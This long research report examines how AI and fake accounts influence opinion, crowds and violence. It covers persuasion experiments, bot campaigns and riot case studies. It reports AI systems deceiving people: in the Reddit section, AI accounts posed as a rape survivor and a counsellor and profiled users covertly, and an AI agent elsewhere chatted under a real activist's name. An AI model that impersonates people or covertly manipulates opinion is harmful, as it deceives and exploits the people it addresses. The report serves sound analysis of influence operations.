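Newer models are also more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with members of the public, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned for a second round after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place.

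| Persuader | Average shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 9.7 points | 4.2 points |

The last row matters most for social media. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 51 words at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A standard post on X holds about 50 words, so a bot replying to strangers there may be about as persuasive as a champion debater, but it can't fit in the large amount of information that made the unrestricted AI better.

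AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children. So it can change what people do as well as how they answer a survey, although persuading someone to give to a well-known charity is easier than changing their vote.

### The undisclosed test on Reddit

None of these experiments shows how persuasive AI is when people think they are arguing with another person. Between late 2024 and early 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested this by running AI accounts on r/changemyview without permission from the forum's users or moderators. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, including some in which the AI claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed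 Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second AI system inferred the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their posting history.

The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told its moderators about the experiment only after it ended. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university, whose ethics commission issued a warning. Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers defended the project as socially valuable but agreed not to publish it. They had deceived people about sexual violence and profiled them without their knowledge, and nobody could decline to take part. Covert influence operations use much the same methods, which makes them difficult to study ethically.

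A draft reported that the AI comments won deltas at three to six times the human rate. This is the closest thing to a field test of undisclosed AI persuasion, but it is weak evidence. The final study never went through review, and the human baseline came from ordinary users, many of whom may have put little effort into their comments. The setting also made persuasion unusually easy, because people go to that forum to have their minds changed, whereas people scrolling through a social media feed usually don't.

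### Opposing views and hostile posts

Researchers have also tested several ways in which a feed might make people more hostile, with mixed results.

*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) is often cited as evidence that bots polarise people. The researchers offered Republicans and Democrats $11 to follow a Twitter bot for a month. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be chance.

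The paper also gives a figure of 0.60 points for the 53 Republicans who correctly answered every question about the bot's tweets. That number is probably too high. The researchers in effect divided the average effect on all 316 Republicans who received the offer by the small share who answered every question correctly, which assumes that the offer had no effect on anybody else. But 121 others answered some of the questions correctly, so they had evidently read some of the tweets and may have changed their views too.

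These bots were automated but not deceptive, since they passed on real statements by real people. The study shows that people can move away from a message they dislike, so a campaign can push opinion in the opposite direction to its posts. It measured policy views, not hostility, so it doesn't show that bots make people hate each other. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from the other side reduced dislike of the other party.

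*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment during the 2020 US election that cut the content 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw less uncivil language and more content from the other side. The experiment had no detectable effect on eight measures, including affective polarisation, and the sample was large enough to make the estimates precise.

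For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that used a language model to find posts on X expressing partisan hatred or support for undemocratic action, and moved those posts up or down in people's feeds. They tested it with 1,256 participants for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The researchers compare this to roughly three years of change in the country's affective polarisation.

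The X experiment is the best evidence that posts in an ordinary feed can affect hostility, because people were scrolling through their own feeds. Its results are compatible with the Facebook study if the anger in posts matters more than which side they come from. This explanation isn't certain, because the experiments also differ in platform, year and how precisely the posts were chosen.

Most of the posts that Piccardi's team moved presumably came from real people, and the software made them more prominent than most operators could. An influence operation could try to get a similar effect without writing its own posts, by buying likes for ones that were already hateful. But to match the result, it would have to change a large part of what people see for days. The IRA supplied 4 posts a day to the average Twitter user in the sample and none to the median user.

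### Planted votes and artificial majorities

Fake accounts can also influence people by making an opinion look popular. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this on a news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments one fake vote as soon as the comments appeared. A fake up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. Comments on politics were among those affected. Fake down-votes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them.

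Although a vote on a comment isn't a change of political opinion, an official reading a comment section sees the score as part of the evidence of public opinion, and real users had added to its distortion. If a platform later deletes the fake accounts and their likes, the genuine likes that followed will remain. One planted vote on a small site is very different from thousands of bought likes on X, where many users may suspect bots.

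Operators can also repeat a message through many accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) tested whether this works better when a language model rewords each copy. The researchers used ChatGPT to reword messages that real disinformation campaigns had posted repeatedly. In a survey experiment with 1,200 Americans, the reworded posts made readers think that more people agreed with the campaign's story, while the identical copies did not. The two versions hardly differed on most other measures. The result fits the University of Passau's finding that a few astroturfing comments can change how people perceive public opinion, and it suggests that varied wording helps make fake support look real.

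In more recent experiments, people have talked directly with groups of AI agents. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. In one condition, all three agents disagreed with the participant throughout. In another, one disagreed and two agreed. The third began the same way, but the two supporters switched sides one after the other. On factual claims, people changed their answers fastest and most when all three agents opposed them throughout. On questions of value, such as policy preferences, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

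The clearest results in that experiment are for how much opinions changed in either direction, not for how far they moved towards the agents. When agents sounded repetitive or scripted, some participants suspected coordinated pressure and held their original view more firmly. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the number of opponents from the effect of the number of opposing arguments, a problem that Usman and Williamson addressed in simulations without human participants.

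Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, kept the persuader constant and added a second AI agent that played a fellow listener. They had 480 people in Japan discuss healthy eating with agents based on GPT-4.1. When the second agent gave in to the arguments after a friendly chat with the participant, people's attitudes shifted 0.63 points more on a five-point scale than when it held out. But compared with having no second agent, the one that gave in made no significant difference, while the one that held out reduced the shift by 0.36 points. This effect of dissent is a disadvantage for an operator on an open platform, where real people can disagree.

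A single voice that gives reasons may sway people nearly as much as a group that gives none. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), 165 people in Russia answered moral dilemmas after hearing answers that went against common moral views. Some heard six actors posing as fellow participants, who gave no reasons. Others heard what they believed was an AI system, which was really a person playing recordings, and it gave either answers alone or answers with a sentence or two of justification. The researchers measured how far people's answers differed from the ones they had heard, so a lower score means more conformity. The score was 1.12 with the six actors, 1.23 with the AI voice that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI voice that gave only answers.

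AI agents can also influence a group when nobody has told them to push a position. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people and agents described abstract shapes to each other for 40 rounds. Agreement was measured by how similar their final descriptions were. When agents made up an eighth of the group, they adapted to the humans and agreement rose by 8%. When agents made up a third, agreement fell by 23%, but they contributed 61% of the words in the final shared vocabulary. At three-quarters, agreement recovered and the agents' way of describing the shapes dominated. People at first avoided phrases from partners they took to be AI, then gradually adopted them.

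Describing shapes has no political stakes and doesn't involve anyone's identity. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, used a question on which people have some disagreement, whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. Their mixed network of humans and AI agents ended up less divided than the all-human one. However, they ran each network only once and asked everyone to write what the group would probably agree with, so the result could be due to chance or the instructions.

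### Why experiments find so much more than exposure studies

Attention probably explains most of the gap. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, reading a 200-word message from an AI shifted opinions by about 7 points, and a conversation added about 3 more. So a message can have a large effect without a dialogue, but only if people read it.

Suppose a post shifts the opinion of everyone who reads it by 7 points, on a scale where opinions have a standard deviation of 30. If everyone who had the post in their timeline read it, a study comparing people with and without it would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If only 5% of them read it, the average effect would fall to 0.35 points, and the study would need about 115,000 people in each group. Eady and colleagues had 1,496 participants in total. Their null result is good evidence that merely having Russian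 posts in a timeline doesn't produce effects as large as those in the laboratory. It doesn't show how reading a lot of these posts affected people, because the sample included hardly anyone who did and most of the exposure went to committed Republicans.

Other differences make experimental effects larger. Researchers usually ask for opinions minutes after the message, and more than half the effect is gone a month later. Participants think about one issue at a time, often one they have no strong feelings about. They hear one side, while a voter in an election hears from both parties, the news and family. In the US presidential race, where most people had made up their minds about Trump long before, even a conversation moved voters by only 1.5 to 3.9 points.

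The large effects found in the laboratory would matter more if operators could get people to talk to them. The MEK-linked operators have already done this with an AI agent that chatted with a real activist's contacts under his name. People give a message from a friend much more attention than a post from a stranger. Nobody has measured how such conversations affect political views outside an experiment, and exposure studies based on public timelines would not detect them.

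Companies have since replaced nearly all the AI systems in these experiments. DC Weekly used GPT-3, which was already old in 2023, and the 2025 studies of persuasion used models from May 2025 or earlier. The group experiments mainly used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and similar models. Even the 2026 contest with debaters, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, no longer includes the strongest systems. The two exposure studies date from before operators could use language models.

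Newer models are probably at least as persuasive, but the improvement so far looks modest. The AI in the 2026 contest shifted opinions by 13 to 14 points, compared with nearly 12 for the best standard model a year earlier, though the two studies used different issues and control groups. Better models may help operators more by making it cheap to hold a million conversations than by making each one more convincing.

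The average effect can also be near zero when a small number of people are strongly affected. If a campaign enrages one voter in 10,000 in a state with 5 million voters, surveys will not detect it and no election result will change, but those 500 people are enough to fill a hall or flood a legislator's inbox for a week.

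## Crowds, violence and vulnerable communities

It is easier to find out whether a crowd gathered than whether opinions changed, because reporters and police can see who turns up. But it is hard to know who would have turned up anyway. People who blame "social media" for a riot may mean false content, fake or automated accounts, the platform's ranking and advertising systems, or organisers who use the platform to plan events offline. These often occur separately. For example, a real person can post a lie under their own name, and ranking software can spread it without bots.

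| Case | False content | Fake or automated accounts | Ranking and adverts | People on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston rallies, 2016 | Mainly a false organiser | Two Russian-run Facebook pages | Targeted adverts | About a dozen protesters, a larger counter-protest |
| Myanmar, 2017 | Invented warnings of attacks | Covert army pages | Suggestions of hateful videos | Soldiers, with some civilians |
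| Stars of David, Paris, 2023 | A staged act | 1,095 bots | Effect unknown | Moldovan painters |
| UK riots, 2024 | False name for a killer | Some, share unknown | Trending lists and search suggestions | Mostly local people |
| Pigs' heads, Paris, 2025 | A staged act | Probably minor beside news coverage | Effect unknown | A travelling team |
| French riots, 2026 | Fake news videos | Covert Russian network | Effect unknown | French protesters |

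### Opposing rallies in Houston

On 21 May 2016 two groups of protesters shouted at each other outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston. The Texas Tribune (2017) reported that Russian operators had run the Facebook pages promoting both sides. Heart of Texas, a page for Texan secession, announced a rally to "Stop Islamification of Texas". United Muslims of America advertised one to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same time and place. Senator Richard Burr, who released the adverts, said the Russians had spent $200 to pit Texans against each other.

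Kruzel (2017), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reported that the pages had more than 250,000 and 328,000 followers, and that nearly 15,000 people would see the adverts. Only about a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim rally, or roughly one in 20,000 of Heart of Texas's followers. The Houston Press, which covered the event at the time, counted about 50 counter-protesters, but David Michael Smith, a local socialist organiser, later told the television station KHOU that there had been about 135.

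The Russian page probably caused the anti-Muslim rally, in the sense that the dozen people there would otherwise have been somewhere else that Saturday, though nobody from the page showed up to lead it. It is much less clear that the second page, United Muslims of America, produced the counter-protest. Smith described his side as people "we" had got out, and one man told the Houston Press that he had driven from Dallas to oppose hatred of Muslims. He would have had the same reason to come without the page.

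The hostility also predated the Houston rally. The Christian Science Monitor's *Are open carry protesters fueling fear outside a Texas mosque?* describes a 2015 protest in Irving, near Dallas, where roughly a dozen armed activists stood outside an Islamic centre. They had a local organiser and almost the same slogan as the Houston rally, so a protest of this size could happen in Texas without Russian help. But the Houston page gave hostile people a place to encourage each other. Two weeks before the rally, according to the civil rights group CAIR (2016), somebody posted on the event page that the Houston Islamic centre needed blowing up, and another person agreed.

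The Russian operators also worked through people who did not know whom they were dealing with. According to the US Senate Intelligence Committee, the operators organised a series of "Florida Goes Trump" rallies, contacted real supporters of Donald Trump and paid participants to portray Hillary Clinton in a cage on a flatbed truck. Because the supporters' enthusiasm was genuine, the events were easy to arrange, and it is difficult to measure how much the operators contributed.

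### Myanmar

The covert pages in Myanmar belonged to the military, which was already killing people. In August 2017 it began operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (2018) called for senior generals to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide. It described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate, in a country where most users regarded Facebook as the internet.

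In its report, the mission called for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts had led to discrimination and violence, and regretted that Facebook couldn't provide data on hate speech in the country. Its chairman went further when he told reporters that social media had played a "determining role", and some people go further still, quoting the mission as having found that Facebook caused the violence.

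The New York Times reported in October 2018 that as many as 700 people worked on the Myanmar military's operation. They set up Facebook pages about pop stars, models and other popular subjects, built up a following, and then used the pages to spread anti-Rohingya material. In September 2017 they warned Buddhists of an imminent Muslim attack and Muslims of an imminent Buddhist attack, apparently to make both groups feel that they needed the army's protection. In August 2018 Facebook removed military-linked pages and accounts with almost 12 million followers, but this figure includes followers of accounts that officers ran openly, such as the commander-in-chief's.

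Some people spread hatred under their own names. In July 2014 the nationalist monk Ashin Wirathu shared a false accusation that a Muslim teashop owner in Mandalay had raped a Buddhist employee. Two people died in the riots that followed. The riots subsided after the authorities blocked Facebook and imposed a curfew, but it is impossible to know which measure worked. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) cites an internal Facebook finding that more than 70% of the views of one Wirathu video came from people Facebook had suggested it to after another video.

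All this makes it likely that Facebook spread hatred of the Rohingya widely, and that the army contributed much of it in disguise. The link to the killings in 2017 is weaker. Soldiers carried out most of them under orders, and serious violence against the Rohingya had also broken out in 2012, when hardly anyone in Myanmar was online. The pages may have had more influence on whether civilians joined in and whether the rest of the country objected, but nobody has measured either effect.

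### The riots after Southport

On 29 July 2024 a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Posts on X soon named the attacker as "Ali Al-Shakati" and claimed he was a Muslim asylum seeker. The name was invented, and the attacker was born in Cardiff. The next evening a crowd attacked police outside a Southport mosque, and riots spread to other English towns and to Belfast over the following week.

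The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 30,000 mentions of the false name on X by the following afternoon, from over 18,000 accounts. That is fewer than two mentions per account, so a handful of busy bots can't have produced most of them, though a large network of quieter ones could have. Much of the visibility came from well-known people. *What the UK riots taught us about social media failure* (Manzi and Rose, 2025) singles out the actor and activist Laurence Fox, whose post calling for the removal of Islam from Britain drew more than 850,000 views. The platforms' own software also promoted the name, with X showing it among trending topics and TikTok suggesting it to people searching for news of the attack.

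A website called Channel3Now published the name in what looked like a news report. The BBC traced the site to a commercial operation with contributors in several countries. Many people had suspected a Russian operation, but the BBC found no evidence of a link to the Russian state.

The prime minister's spokesman said that August that bots, possibly with state backing, had amplified false claims. The official reviews that followed put the weight elsewhere:

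- Ofcom, the communications regulator, found a clear connection in October 2024 between online activity and the violence, and stressed posts by high-profile accounts and the role of recommendation algorithms.
- The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee concluded in April 2025 that a lack of official information about the attacker had left a vacuum for falsehoods to fill.
- The police inspectorate for England and Wales found no conclusive evidence in May 2025 that any specific group or network had planned and coordinated the disorder. It pointed to grievances that included deprivation, immigration and falling trust in the police.
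- The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee blamed recommendation algorithms and advertising-based business models in July 2025.

Bots may well have repeated the false name, but none of these findings depends on them. Some researchers attribute a larger role to coordinated accounts. A talk announced by EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels group that studies disinformation, presented University of Amsterdam research on how coordinated messaging on X and Facebook "helped ignite" the riots. The researchers used a tool that looks for accounts posting the same thing within a short time of each other. Such tools can also flag people who are posting sincerely.

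*The 2024 Riots of Merseyside* found that hateful posts spiked around the same time as the unrest, but the number of posts didn't predict violence. The rate of reposting correlated with it most closely, and a small group of tightly connected users supplied most of the material that others passed on. Causation could run in both directions, because people also post more during a riot. *When Lies Go Viral*, a review of 40 sources, describes a feedback loop in which falsehoods led to violence and footage of the violence then served as proof of the falsehoods. Because the review relies on journalism and official documents, it can't show how many rioters would have stayed at home without the false name.

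A call to riot on 7 August spread across the country with an online list of immigration lawyers' offices and advice centres as targets, but it mostly failed. Few rioters came to most of the sites, and thousands of anti-racism demonstrators turned out instead. The courts had already started jailing people, which may have deterred others.

### Staged acts in Paris

Operators can also create a real event and then publicise it. In late October 2023, three weeks after Hamas attacked Israel, about 250 blue Stars of David appeared on walls in Paris and its suburbs. The Paris police chief was among those who initially suspected that the stars were part of a wave of antisemitic acts, and with good reason. According to the Associated Press' *France blames Russia for an online effort to whip up controversy* (2023), the authorities had counted more than 1,150 such acts since the attack, nearly three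 times as many as in all of 2022.

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign manipulation online, found that 1,095 bots published 2,589 posts on X about the stars in under two weeks. The bots belonged to a Russian network known as Recent Reliable News or Doppelgänger. Their first posts appeared on the evening of 28 October, 48 hours before other photos of the stars began to appear on X. This timing is the strongest evidence in the case because it suggests that whoever ran the bots knew about the graffiti in advance.

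Police detained two Moldovans, whom France later deported. In February 2024 France's domestic intelligence agency attributed the operation to the FSB, Russia's security service, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia orchestrates the spray painting of stars of David in Paris*. Russia denies running such campaigns (Fortune, 2024).

Viginum's figures show that the operators tried to inflame the controversy, but don't measure how much their posts added to it. The bots averaged only 2.4 posts each, and the figures don't include views. Frightened residents, politicians and reporters would have talked about 250 Stars of David painted on Paris walls even without the bots, so the graffiti probably contributed more to the controversy than the posts did.

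The stars misled officials about who was threatening French Jews on this occasion, but the wave of antisemitic acts was real and frightening. An official who concluded from the Russian link that the whole wave was fake would have made a worse mistake than the police chief.

In May 2024, vandals put red handprints on the wall honouring people who rescued Jews, outside the Paris Holocaust memorial. Renault (2026), who attended the trial, reports in *Des mains rouges dans les rues de Paris* that one of the men received about $1,200 and another $600. Local authorities, French media and Doppelgänger's fake accounts spread the pictures, and the controversy lasted for weeks. The defendants said they had done it for the money, but the court found that the acts were part of a coordinated operation to stir up opinion and exploit existing divisions (Euronews, 2025).

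In the best documented recent case, somebody left pigs' heads marked with President Macron's name outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris in September 2025. A Serbian court later convicted three men of the crime and found that Russian intelligence had directed them. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) obtained the planners' own files for *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*. The files point to the Social Design Agency, a Russian public relations firm, and to officials in the Russian presidential administration who oversaw its work.

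One file, a report on "Operation Pig's Head", describes how six operatives arrived in Paris on 7 September, scouted the sites the next day, delivered the pigs' heads the following night and left the country. It ends with a long list of news articles, presented as evidence of success. The list suggests that the planners cared mainly about getting journalists to cover the act, which requires no bots. According to another file, an attack on synagogues with green paint was meant to make the French authorities look unable to stop antisemitism among Muslims.

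The files also contain a 2023 plan to escalate anti-government protests in NATO countries, and describe organising mass protests there as an important supporting measure. Another plan was to have a statue of Charles de Gaulle defaced by vandals who had to believe they were working for Ukraine. That attack seems never to have happened. The operations got headlines, but the files and the court verdicts don't identify any riot or attack by other people that resulted from them.

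### Unrest that operators joined late

France and Italy blamed foreign powers for unrest in their countries in October 2026, but Euronews' *Foreign actors exploited Europe’s riots, did not start them* (2026) found no evidence that such powers had sparked it. Alliance4Europe's *EU Unrest Report* (2026) likewise concluded that the French protests had domestic causes and found no evidence that a foreign actor had started them.

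A covert Russian network exploited the French riots by spreading videos that impersonated Western media, according to an EU analysis described in The Straits Times' *Covert Russian network exploited French riots on social media, EU report says* (2026). Some videos falsely claimed that migrants had raped protesters, and others that terrorist attacks were imminent. Other hostile material came from accounts whose owners readers could identify. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli, MAGA-linked accounts amplified 'hostile narratives' about France riots* refers to the ten most-viewed X posts from Israeli officials, government accounts, media outlets and influencers, which linked the unrest to migration and radical Islamism.

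Investigators will find bots around almost any large protest, so their presence is weak evidence of its cause. In January 2026 the analytics firm PeakMetrics attributed 34.5% of 2.2 million English-language posts about immigration raids in Minneapolis to bots or other automated activity, according to Axios' *Bots fuel social media discourse about ICE in Minneapolis* (2026). The firm called this level typical for newsworthy events. The 34.5% figure depends on the accuracy of the firm's detector. Of the bot posts, 97% were reposts, and they supported the raids on X and opposed them on Reddit.

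DFRLab's *Inauthentic networks fuel Poland’s border vigilante movement* (2026) found fake pages and AI-generated media promoting citizen patrols on the German border, but the patrols came first and set off the surge of online posts. In Belfast in 2026, some of the online material came before the crowds. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found AI-generated posters advertising protests that later turned into riots. A real local organiser can make such a poster in a minute, so the posters are not evidence of fake accounts. ISD also found that five of the ten most-liked posts calling for "remigration" (the mass removal of immigrants) after attacks in Belfast and Southampton came from outside the UK.

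### Does access to social media cause violence?

Case studies can't show what would have happened without social media, but economists have found situations in which some places had more of it than others for reasons unrelated to hatred.

Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied 3,335 attacks on refugees in Germany over about two years. They measured weekly hostile attention to refugees by counting posts about them on the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD. In weeks with more of these posts, attacks rose more in municipalities where many people used the page than in those where few did.

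That pattern alone could mean that places more hostile to refugees have both more AfD followers and more violence when refugees are in the news. The researchers therefore looked at local internet outages and weeks when Facebook had major disruptions. In both cases, the extra violence in high-use areas largely disappeared. An outage doesn't make anyone less hostile to refugees, so this is good evidence that Facebook helped turn hostility into attacks. An early version of the paper estimated that there would have been 446 fewer attacks, or 13%, if the AfD's page had never posted about refugees.

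*Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) compared ethnic hate crimes between 2007 and 2015 in Russian cities that had adopted VKontakte, the country's largest social network, at different times. Among the network's first users were fellow students of its founder, Pavel Durov, at St Petersburg State University. Cities that happened to have sent more students there in Durov's years therefore got the network earlier than similar cities whose students had attended a few years before or after. More VKontakte users led to more hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalism had been strong before the network existed. The effect was larger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that the network helped people who already shared a hatred to find each other.

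*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) used the same accident to study the demonstrations that followed Russia's disputed parliamentary election in December 2011. A 10% increase in VKontakte users in a city raised the probability of a protest there by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. The network seems to have made protests easier to organise, but it didn't make people more critical of the government overall.

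These studies show that access to social media can bring people onto the streets and increase violence against minorities. They don't test fake accounts. Most of the content involved presumably came from real people, and in Germany it came from a party posting under its own name. If 10% of the German posts had come from fake accounts and had the same effect as the rest, removing them would have prevented about 45 of the 3,335 attacks. A reduction of that size would matter to the people attacked, but it would be very hard to detect.

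### Black Americans and the Russian pages

The Senate Intelligence Committee found that Russia's Internet Research Agency targeted no group of Americans more than Black Americans. More than 66% of the agency's Facebook adverts contained a term related to race, and its Blacktivist page drew 11.2 million engagements. Five of the agency's ten most popular Instagram accounts focused on Black issues and audiences, and 96% of its YouTube content dealt with race and police brutality.

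The operators also recruited people. One activist received roughly $700 to teach 12 self-defence classes in a park for an IRA page called BlackFist. Another page, Black4Black, offered free promotion to Black-owned businesses in Cleveland in return for personal information. The classes were real and may have been useful to those who attended, but a foreign organisation was collecting contacts in a community that had not agreed to deal with it.

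Before the 2016 election, the IRA used some of the pages to tell Black voters to stay at home or vote for a minor candidate. Researchers who advised the committee found no similar effort to discourage conservatives. Black turnout fell from 66.6% in 2012 to 59.6% in 2016, according to the Census Bureau, but Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot and several states had changed their voting rules. Nobody has separated the IRA's effect from these other causes, and it may be close to zero. The studies of exposure to IRA tweets can't settle this because they did not cover Facebook or Instagram, where the IRA concentrated its outreach to Black audiences.

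### The US military's campaign in the Philippines

Reuters reported in June 2024 that the US military had used fake accounts to discredit Chinese Covid-19 vaccines. The campaign began in the Philippines in 2020, spread to Central Asia and the Middle East, and ended in mid-2021. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that posed as Filipinos, many of them using a Tagalog slogan that means "China is the virus". The accounts attacked Chinese masks, test kits and Sinovac, the first Covid vaccine to reach the Philippines. Elsewhere, posts told Muslims that Chinese vaccines might contain pork gelatine. After Reuters asked about the accounts, X removed them and concluded they were part of a coordinated bot campaign.

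The campaign was meant to hurt China's reputation, but it endangered Filipinos, who had little choice of vaccine. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated. The accounts were not a major cause of that low number, because vaccines were scarce and many Filipinos had distrusted them since a 2017 scandal over a dengue vaccine. But that distrust made the campaign more dangerous, because the campaign gave people who were already hesitant another reason to refuse. Reuters didn't estimate how many people refused because of it, and the number would be hard to work out now.

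### Harassment of Chinese dissidents

Some campaigns don't need to persuade anybody. The Chinese police unit whose status reports turned up in ChatGPT wanted particular people to stop talking. OpenAI describes what the unit said it had done to several of them and checked the claims against public posts:

- Operators made a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian and posted them in bulk. Voice of America had reported such posts in 2023, and OpenAI found an X account from that August called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee".
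- They posted abuse under Hui Bo's tweets, provoked him into replying and then filed thousands of reports against the replies. They also created dozens of copies of his account. In November 2025 his account was under restrictions, and a search for his name brought up the copies first.
- They opened fake accounts for dissidents on Bluesky, so that the impostors would be there before the real people arrived.
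- They used more than 50 accounts against one pro-Taiwan user, who received terrorist images in direct messages.

The unit also worked offline. By its own account, its operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their statements had broken the law. Plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives in China, then circulated photographs online that presented the posters as the work of local people.

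The results were mixed. The unit claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up, but it had a reason to claim success. The accounts of Hui and Li Ying ("Teacher Li"), one of the best-known dissidents on X, were still active at the end of November 2025. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that the Chinese operators behind the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign had also asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li, and that ChatGPT had refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. The same group posed as Chinese immigrants in the US to urge a former Chinese police officer on YouTube to talk about America's failings.

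Engagement is a poor measure of harassment because a threat only has to reach the person it targets. If that person stops posting, officials who follow the debate will see fewer critics of the Chinese government, and they cannot measure how much criticism has been withheld.

### Why small communities are easier to flood

An operator needs far fewer posts to dominate a small conversation than a large one. Suppose 300 fake accounts each post twice a day, producing 600 posts. On a national topic with 200,000 genuine posts a day, those 600 make up 0.3% of the total. In a discussion among exiles from one region, with 200 genuine posts a day, they make up 75%.

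Small communities often have weaker defences too. Platforms employ fewer moderators for minority languages, and Reuters found that in early 2015 Facebook had only two people who could review posts in Burmese. A small community may have no newspaper to check a rumour, and its members may have good reasons to believe a threat. But they often know each other, so a newcomer with strong opinions and no friends may stand out more than on a national hashtag.

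Harm to a small community would almost never show in national averages. If a campaign lowered turnout by five points in a group that makes up 1% of voters, national turnout would fall by 0.05 points. A national poll of 1,500 people would include about 15 members of the group. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall by comparing two surveys, researchers would need about 1,500 members in each, which would mean questioning about 150,000 people nationally for each survey. They would do better to survey the community directly, and to ask members whether they are afraid and whether they avoid speaking out, as well as what they think.

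## How officials read public opinion: surveys and field experiments

Polls can overlook a small community, and many politicians find other sources more useful. Walgrave and Soontjens surveyed almost 900 sitting politicians, who rated direct contact with citizens and traditional news media as the most useful. Staff in the US Congress also value direct contact. The Congressional Management Foundation (2017), a nonprofit that works with congressional offices, surveyed them in 2004, 2010 and 2015. Each time, at least 94% said that constituents who visited in person would have at least some influence on a lawmaker who hadn't yet decided.

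A bot can't visit an office, so this preference gives officials some protection. But the people who get in touch are a small and unusual part of the public, so even genuine letters can mislead a legislator. *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Neblo, 2025) reports a survey of 1,001 American adults in which about 22% said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. Neblo puts the true share at about one in seven, because people exaggerate how politically active they are. College graduates are more likely than other people to get in touch.

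### How far politicians misjudge their voters

*Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) measured how wrong politicians' impressions of public opinion were. It used 3,765 survey responses from US state legislators and candidates, collected in 2012 and 2014 and covering nine issues. In the main survey, politicians estimated what percentage of people in their district would agree with statements on subjects such as abortion, immigration and gun control. The researchers compared these estimates with how people in those districts answered the same questions in a survey of 56,200 Americans.

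Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their voters were. On average, they put support for same-sex marriage at 49.6% when it was 56.6%. They thought almost 32% of their constituents wanted to abolish all federal welfare programmes, but the true figure was about 9%. The largest error, about 36 percentage points, was on background checks for guns. The researchers estimate that more than 70% of people in every district supported these checks.

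Republican politicians overestimated support for the conservative position by more than 10 points on every issue, and often by more than 20. In districts evenly split on same-sex marriage, the average Republican politician believed that opponents outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one. Democrats also overestimated conservative support on all but one issue, but by smaller amounts.

These politicians had some sense of opinion in their districts, since those in more liberal districts gave more liberal estimates. But the estimates as a whole were too conservative. An error that most members share can affect how a legislature votes, because it doesn't cancel out as random errors largely would.

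Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians overestimate how conservative their constituents are partly because of who contacts them. In 2008 Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House of Representatives. In districts with a Republican member, Republicans were 50% of residents but 62% of those who had contacted the member. A member who treated these contacts as a fair sample would think the district more conservative than it is.

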